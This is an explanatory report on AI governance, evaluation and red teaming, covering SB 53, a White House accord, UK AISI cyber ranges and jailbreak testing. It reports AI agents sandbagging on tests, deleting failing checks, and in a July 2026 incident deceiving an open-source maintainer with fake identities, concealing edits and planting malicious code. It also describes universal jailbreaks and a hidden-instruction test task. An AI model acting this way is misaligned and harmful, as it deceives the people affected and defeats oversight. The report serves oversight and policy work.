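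Access during training could matter a great deal. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that if models develop dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving their users, they will probably do so during training. Dean Ball, who also devised the scheme for licensed private auditors, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, say the public's dependence on developers to learn about such tendencies "may be disturbing". But they expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more independent auditors.

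### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large AI developers as companies, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Many AI laws apply instead to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but such a threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Computation is also hard to count. For example, if a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, it is unclear whether they should count the repeated work twice.

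The paper's sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The figure is only an example, but officials who know nothing about machine learning could track a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

Once a law covers a company, it can address all of the company's risky activities, including how it vets staff and uses unreleased models. It can also address risks that arise when models are combined. A developer might have a very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Each might look acceptable in its own test, but somebody could use them together. The paper compares AI developers to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous because of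 something the manufacturer does after they leave the factory.

This approach also avoids arguments about whether an adjusted model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found and how they tested for them. Developers would file another report when they made a major decision that could cause severe harm. The paper advises against a law that applies only to models with known dangerous properties, because developers could avoid the law by not looking for those properties.

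A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending between several subsidiaries, but the paper points out that banking and labour law already treat related companies as one. It offers no good answer to the problem of smaller developers producing dangerous models. It presents disclosure as the minimum and describes stronger options, up to the kind of constant inspection used at nuclear plants, without choosing among them.

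### California's disclosure law

California adopted a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justifies the law on the grounds that the public would benefit from knowing what companies learn in their own research, and that policymakers should "leverage industry expertise". Major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The lawmakers also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

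The law uses both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold, set at the same levels as in the Illinois audit law. Developers that exceed only the computing threshold have lighter duties than those that exceed both. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these thresholds.

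A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which any outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and must report serious incidents.

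SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator knows that a fuller version exists.

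Employees may be the only people who know that a company left out a test. SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who win a case under these protections can recover lawyers' fees.

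### Reading a system card

To enforce such a law, the state needs people who can tell whether the evidence in a system card supports its claims. In an invented example, the developer of a model released in 2026 claims in its system card that the model gives beginners "no significant help" with the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon. The evidence is a trial in which 40 volunteers planned a harmless experiment that required similar skills. Half used the model and half used a search engine. Experts judged that 8 of the 20 people with the model produced a workable plan, compared with 4 of the 20 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the developer concluded that the risk was low.

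A statistician would notice that the trial was too small to support this conclusion. The model's users succeeded 20 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 48 points better, so the result is compatible with both no help and a great deal of help. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 40%, the developer would have needed about 80 people in each group, and it is reasonable to ask why it stopped at 20.

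The next step is to compare the card with the developer's safety framework. The volunteers' success rate doubled, so if the framework's danger threshold is a doubling of a beginner's chance of success, the developer must explain why it doesn't think the model reached it. If the developer also promised in the framework to run a trial with trained biologists, and the card has no results from one, a test is missing.

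Someone who has run model tests would also ask whether the model refused some of the volunteers' questions. If it did, the trial measured the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge, and its results are little evidence of what a person who got past the safeguards could learn. If the card mentions "input from outside experts", the tester would ask whether those experts ran the trial or commented on a draft.

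Readers also need to know whether the developer tested the version it released. OpenAI said the released GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter safeguards than the version UK AISI tested. A competent reader would ask which safeguards OpenAI had changed, who had tried to break them and how often those attempts had succeeded.

Officials can think of these questions without a laboratory or access to the model, but they may need legal powers to get the answers. In the invented case, an investigator would request the trial's original plan, the experts' marks and the records of any other trials. If the developer had run a second trial with 200 people, found that the model helped them a great deal and left that trial out of the card, the card would be misleading and the company would struggle to show good faith. If the developer had only read too much into a small trial, the state would probably need an expert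 witness to show that the claim was unreasonable. So the state needs investigators and lawyers as well as a statistician, an experienced evaluator and specialists in subjects such as biology.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. In December, the companies agreed on dates for carrying them out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with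 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | Dates agreed in December | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which tests to run and what counts as a pass |
| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
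| Independent assessments by an external auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | What qualifications and methods the auditor needs |
| An independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its results or send them to the government. The accord goes further than SB 53 by calling for an external auditor, but the auditor reports to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the accord, it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

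Some arrangements for monitoring the accord are known. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Another member is building a system for developers to warn the government about problems such as hacks. The group didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

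Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the group, said that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us" they had done their work. In the interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. Verifying compliance would require much the same skills as enforcing SB 53. The steps set for December are appointments, standards and a board review, and none of them gives officials a right to see an auditor's report.

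The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, but it could still have legal effects. Voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The agency might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one. Some Democrats in Congress argue that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

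### Can disclosure be trusted?

Developers can mislead people by reporting selectively. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets each developer choose its tests and danger thresholds. A company that expects an embarrassing result can choose an easier test and report the score truthfully. The penalties for misleading statements may not apply, because the reported score is accurate.

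Comparing companies helps with this problem. If four developers test whether their models would sabotage safety research and a fifth doesn't, officials can ask the fifth why. Scores are harder to compare. California's lawmakers called for "standardized" reporting, but each company writes its own framework, so two scores for hacking ability may come from different tasks.

Competition gives developers another reason to weaken their testing. A company whose rival is about to release a model may shorten its own trials or accept a result just over its danger threshold. A disclosure law makes this easier to notice, and it puts honest developers at less of a disadvantage because their large rivals have to publish results too. But SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks, so a developer could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain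 the change a month later. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to publish the change before the release.

The system costs the state little because developers pay for the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. If all of them sent California a summary of internal risks every three months, the state would receive 20 to 40 a year, which a small team could read alongside the system cards. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. If nobody in the state government can recognise a trial that is too small, the penalties won't deter many companies from making exaggerated claims.

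Disclosure also carries less risk of locking bad rules into law. If a statute had required the UK AISI test that GPT-6.2 Astra made obsolete, developers might have had to keep running it until lawmakers amended the law. Under SB 53, developers can replace an obsolete test themselves. They can also replace a good test with a worse one, so officials need enough expertise to tell the difference.

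## Whether a public team can measure what a model can do

Governments need people who can measure a model's abilities, whether officials run the tests themselves, check an auditor's work or read a developer's results. The best-documented public example is "The Last Ones", a hacking test that UK AISI built on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Running such a test and interpreting its results takes several kinds of specialist.

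### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

A threat analyst starts with risk modelling, such as working out how a gang could get from one employee's computer to the whole company's network and then demand a ransom. The AI Security Institute also aims to decide before a test which results would warrant action, which would make it harder to raise the threshold after seeing an inconvenient score.

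The tester then has to define the ability precisely. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of testing bodies in nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to write down what they are measuring, what they are leaving out and why the tasks are relevant. "Hacking" is too broad to test, but "taking over a small, undefended company network from the inside, without human help" is narrow enough.

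Security engineers build the tasks. UK AISI uses two kinds. In a narrow task, the model exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Narrow tasks test specific skills in isolation, but a real attack combines many skills in sequence. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks such as The Last Ones, test the whole sequence. UK AISI had only two cyber ranges in May 2026, so its results may depend heavily on the quirks of one network.

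Engineers also need to check why a model failed. UK AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computers, so the result was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A minister who saw only the score could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

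### Setting a human baseline

To judge what completing 32 steps shows, an official needs to know how hard they are. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

Timing people properly takes a researcher who is used to running experiments on human volunteers. The researcher has to decide how skilled the volunteers should be, whether they may use the internet, how long they get and whether to reward good results. The volunteers' skill level should depend on the threat being assessed, because a model will look strong next to beginners and weak next to the best professionals.

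With a baseline, testers can express a score as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A time horizon is easier to understand than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, but its accuracy depends on the human timings. The institute has few of these for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

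### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is a job for machine-learning engineers. If they do it badly, the score partly measures their own lack of skill.

A test's computing budget alone can change the result. UK AISI limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so its result of 3 out of 10 may well understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

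Small changes to a prompt can also affect scores. In July 2026 the US centre CAISSI (its reports from this period use its earlier name, CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai supplied a prompt that asked the model to give its explanation, exact answer and confidence in a fixed format. Without that prompt, the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

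The team also had to make sure that it was running the model properly. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, CAISI downloaded it and ran it on rented servers. Compressing a model saves computing power but can make it perform worse. CAISI chose the compressed version that Z.ai seemed to offer its users, then checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's published scores. A team that skips this check may report a fault in its own set-up as a weakness in the model.

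Too much adjustment causes the opposite problem. NAAIMES says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is refining prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The published result of a 100-question test might therefore use only 25 questions. A cyber range is harder to divide because it is a single network with one chain of steps.

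When evaluators compare models, NAAIMES advises them always to use the same scoring rules, but it accepts that the prompts may differ if the purpose is to find each model's best performance. A model's poor result with one prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a better prompt.

### Running and scoring the test

Software engineers run the test, starting with a few questions to catch faults before they spend the whole budget. They need to repeat each task because answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. One possible cause is the way the provider's computers group requests. They should also keep full records of what the model read, wrote and did, along with its exact version and settings. Otherwise nobody can investigate a surprising score.

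A computer can easily check whether a model found a flag. An essay on how to commit fraud is harder to mark, so testers often use another AI model as the judge, with a marking guide written by experts. NAAIMES warns that automatic marking tempts testers to test what a machine can mark easily instead of what they want to measure.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the network tried out these methods together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, testers gave two AI agents 158 tasks, half for each risk, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The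 agents used simulated tools so that failures could not hurt anyone, but this made the tasks less realistic.

Two AI judges marked the agents' behaviour. People then marked it again, and the researchers measured how often these people disagreed with the judges. But they could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. The developer of one judge claimed support only for English, but that judge marked work in all nine languages. An agent could also fail some tasks because it couldn't operate the tools, so a low pass rate didn't necessarily mean that it was dangerous.

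Seah and colleagues present the exercise as a way to improve methods and don't treat the scores as its main result. The exercise also shows a practical benefit of working together, because each institute could supply native speakers to check translations and read answers. Few governments employ evaluators fluent in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili.

### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts don't mean that the model's true success rate is 30%. A statistician would calculate a range of rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval is a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples:

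centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here, p is the share of successful attempts, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the centre is about 36% and the half-width about 25 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If testers repeated the experiment many times, roughly 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

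| Model on The Last Ones | Results published | Complete attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11%–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31%–83% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11%–60% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2%–40% |

The Kimi K3 result comes from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

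The first two rows include too few attempts to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as reliable. Its success rate was 30 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points lower to 60 points higher. If both versions had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the testers would need about 40 attempts with each version. At up to 100 million tokens an attempt, each version would need up to 4 billion tokens.

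UK AISI had other evidence of improvement. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers can also look at how far each attempt got. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These averages are more informative than a count of complete attempts, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the steps aren't equal units of work. The later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Ten attempts at 32 steps are also less informative than 320 separate tests, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

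For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. Completing a task once is enough to show that the model can do it under the test conditions. Even if the true rate were only 11%, an attacker who could try ten times without getting caught would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A score of 0 out of 10 is much less informative, because the Wilson interval for the true rate still reaches 28%.

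The interval covers only chance variation between attempts on this network. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. More attempts on the same range wouldn't settle that. The institute would have to build a harder range, and it plans to add active defences.

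Error margins also do not always reflect changes in the testers' own methods. In early July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench. This public test measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Later that month, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same test. Chance or a change in the settings could explain the gap, and a reader needs a record of both set-ups to tell which. In guidance on statistics, NIST argues that evaluators should state their statistical model, which would at least show which sources of error they had counted.

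### Writing a finding that an official can use

Officials who have to act on a result rarely have time to read the test records. A technical writer, or an evaluator who writes well, has to tell them what happened without making it sound more certain than it is. For the April test, a good finding might read:

*The model took over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, without human help. It started from inside the network, and nobody was defending it. Its true success rate on this network is probably between 11% and 60%. We don't know whether it could do the same to a well-defended company.*

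"Mythos Preview can hack 30% of companies" would be shorter and wrong.

In February 2026, the international network published points of agreement on how to evaluate AI, after a meeting that CAISI had hosted in San Diego two months earlier (CAISI, 2026). The network's members agree that a report should explain its purpose and methods, describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty and make its main findings clear to non-specialists. They also agree that evaluators should check their results for faults, even when money is short, and consider whether a model behaves differently in other languages.

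Their open questions matter just as much to a small public team. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members had not settled which checks to prioritise when resources are limited, or how much to publish when a detailed method could help somebody reproduce a dangerous ability. They also disagreed about whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability could lead to harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), reasonably suggests that a report should contain enough for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

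CAISI's reports on Chinese models were a good example of how to do this. They set the developer's claims next to the centre's own results and used scores to show how far a model lagged in time. The July report found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier. An official can use that gap to judge how long an American lead might last. In November 2025, CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but lagged behind leading American ones.

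To make such comparisons, CAISI's statisticians used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It puts models on one scale even if they weren't all given the same tests. But a model's position on the scale can seem more certain than the data justify. Kimi K3's position was based on a single test with 41 tasks, so the joint assessment gave it a wider margin of error.

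In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July.

### Why careful tests can mislead

**Tasks can be too short** to measure how capable the newest models are. UK AISI's longest narrow task in May 2026 would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Each model had a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what the institute allowed on its ranges. When a model completes every task, testers can tell that it is at least as capable as the tasks require, but not how much more capable it is.

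UK AISI kept the small budget because it couldn't calculate time horizons without it. The limit keeps scores comparable over time but understates what the models can do. On this measure, the institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than its November estimate of eight months. When any single model was left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The direction of the trend is therefore fairly secure, but the latest models did so well that the institute couldn't tell whether the trend had sped up again or these models were exceptions.

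**Leaked test items** can make a model look better than it is. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train on them, even by accident. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored about 12 points below Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and kept private, the gap was 19 points, and GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked public test items could explain these results, but the results don't prove a leak, because PortBench tests a different skill, rewriting a program in another programming language.

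The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private, and NIST is building a testbed that does this, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July (NIST, 2026). Organisations contribute data that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests. Running the testbed takes both evaluators and people who can look after other organisations' data.

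Governments can't yet learn much about dangerous abilities from AITE, which opened with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers take part voluntarily, and NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar scores on other data or tasks. For now, AITE is useful as a trial of how a public body can keep test data secret while publishing comparable results.

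**Models that recognise a test** may behave differently during it. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 points to evidence that some models are starting to underperform in safety tests, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Testers can look for signs of recognition in what a model writes, such as a remark that the situation looks artificial, and report them with the score. But a model may respond to the same clues without mentioning them, and NAAIMES describes measuring these unstated responses as an open research problem.

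**Cheating** can inflate a score. NAAIMES lists cases of models searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or deleting the checks that their program was failing. According to NIST, the US centre published an account in December 2025 of such cases and of the AI tools it used to search test records for them. Those tools make mistakes, so someone who knows the subject still has to read a sample of the records. Cutting off internet access helps, but testers may want a hacking agent to have the same resources as a human attacker.

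UK AISI's testers made that choice in July 2026. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, explaining how other agents could reuse its accounts. Later agents working on the same challenge found the material and used it. This broke the rules and also made the Wilson interval invalid, because it assumes that attempts are independent.

### The July 2026 containment failure

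UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Its testers did 122 runs across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

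In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

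The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

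The agents used an internet connection that the testers had deliberately left open for downloading tools. They didn't break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to protect the institute's other computers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* makes the same point. In some runs, the testers had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. This error doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. The testers hadn't specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because they hadn't previously thought such instructions necessary.

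These figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere. Nine of its 43 runs included unauthorised actions, but one agent's sustained effort produced most of these actions, and some later agents used what others had left behind. The institute also couldn't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise would be less alarming, but just as dangerous to the maintainer.

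A public team that runs tests like these needs **network engineers** who can give an agent the tools it needs without full internet access. They could allow connections only to approved websites, or copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand. UK AISI already used such fine-grained controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Testers will have to justify internet access each time. Restricting the network may lower some scores, and a real attacker has no such limits, so the report should record the restriction.

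A public team also needs **people to watch the tests as they run**, with software that can flag or block an action before it reaches anyone outside the test. They must know enough about hacking to tell an attack on the simulated company from an attack on a real one, and they need the authority to stop an expensive test without asking the evaluators who want its results. Agents work through the night, so monitoring only during office hours would leave long gaps.

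Test designers have to make sure that each task has a permitted solution and that the instructions state what is off limits. They also need to reconsider old decisions when a stronger model arrives. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that its staff may have missed, which requires records of those evaluations.

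## What public red teaming adds to the developers' own

Capability evaluations produce a score, whereas red teamers look for ways past a model's safeguards. A single reliable method is enough to show that a criminal might get past them too. If the red teamers find nothing, the safeguards may still have a flaw that a more skilled team, or the same team with another week, would have found. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work unless the testers report how hard they looked.

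Developers already do a lot of red teaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of tests on its biological safeguards across three campaigns. A government gains little by paying for the same tests again. The AI Security Institute's red team aims to help governments understand the risks and to help developers improve their security. So a public team has to find flaws that developers missed, or tell ministers something that developers wouldn't.

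### From threat model to retest

A red-teaming campaign starts with a threat model, which is based on the same kind of risk modelling used for capability evaluations. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI uses three cyberattack scenarios: a break-in to industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI expects an attacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model to get meaningful help.

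That estimate affects what the testers look for. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. If it works on only one request, an attacker has to find another for the next step, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

The testers and the developer then agree on rules of engagement. These state which systems the testers may attack, what is off limits, how to store dangerous answers and who can stop the test. They should also state how quickly testers must report an accident. UK AISI stopped its tests on 28 July 2026 after agents attacked a real software project, but it didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI plans to set clearer procedures for notifying the people affected and better conditions for stopping a test in future outside testing.

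The next decision is how much access to give testers. Those who have only the public product spend much of their time guessing how its filters work. Anthropic gave government testers several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about the safeguards and the filters' score for each attempt (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers lack this access, and OpenAI points out that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without it. A report on a flaw should therefore state what access the testers had.

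Testers also rate how severe each flaw is. A jailbreak is worse if it is universal, if a beginner could repeat it, and if the developer's monitoring wouldn't detect it. Severity also depends on the quality of the model's answers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cautions that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

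The testers send the developer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The developer can then block that attack, retrain a filter or redesign the safeguards. Stricter safeguards also refuse more harmless requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters, the model wrongly refused about 1% of harmless biology requests, compared with about 8% for GPT-5.5, but it gave unsafe answers to nearly 6% of the most serious biological requests, up from about 4%.

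Finally, the testers should repeat the old attack and look for new ones, because a filter trained to stop one attack may miss a close variation. UK AISI's campaign against GPT-5.5 in April 2026 failed at this step. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault. Other outside testers had also attacked the model, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified from their campaigns. That is useful, but the public can't tell from it whether UK AISI's attack still worked.

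### The people a red team needs

A red team needs machine-learning specialists, who understand how models and filters fail and who design attacks on them. It also needs security testers, who examine the product around the model, including its browser, its stored passwords and its links to other services.

An example from July 2025 shows why security testers and machine-learning specialists should work together. CAISSI, then called CAISI, was testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The team found two software flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model, and this succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A conventional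 security tester might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a machine-learning specialist might never have found them.

Biologists and chemists judge whether a dangerous answer would work. The Star reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's red team got one chatbot to produce step-by-step instructions for making anthrax at home. A computer scientist would find a recipe with a crucial step missing as alarming as a correct one. Subject experts also know which harmless-sounding questions a real weapon-maker would get stuck on, and they can stop the team from wasting time on answers that are already in textbooks.

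**Social scientists** are more useful when the harm happens to the user, as in fraud, manipulation or emotional dependence. They study how ordinary people talk to chatbots, which may be very different from how security experts do. In June 2026, for instance, the AI Security Institute released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Its designers based the questions on how real users raise the subject, in five languages and in both text and speech.

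Software now does much of the repetitive work. UK AISI's testers use their own program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts, which would take a person weeks to write. Anthropic reports that government testers built systems that repeatedly improve a weak jailbreak, and that one of these systems had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself.

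Developers also use automation to repeat old attacks after every update. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes testing the model against jailbreaks from earlier campaigns, then running new rounds of automated attacks. A team therefore needs fewer people to write prompts by hand, but it still needs people who can choose a realistic threat, tell working instructions from nonsense and decide which of many successful attacks matter. It also needs engineers to build and maintain the attack software.

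### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, it tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

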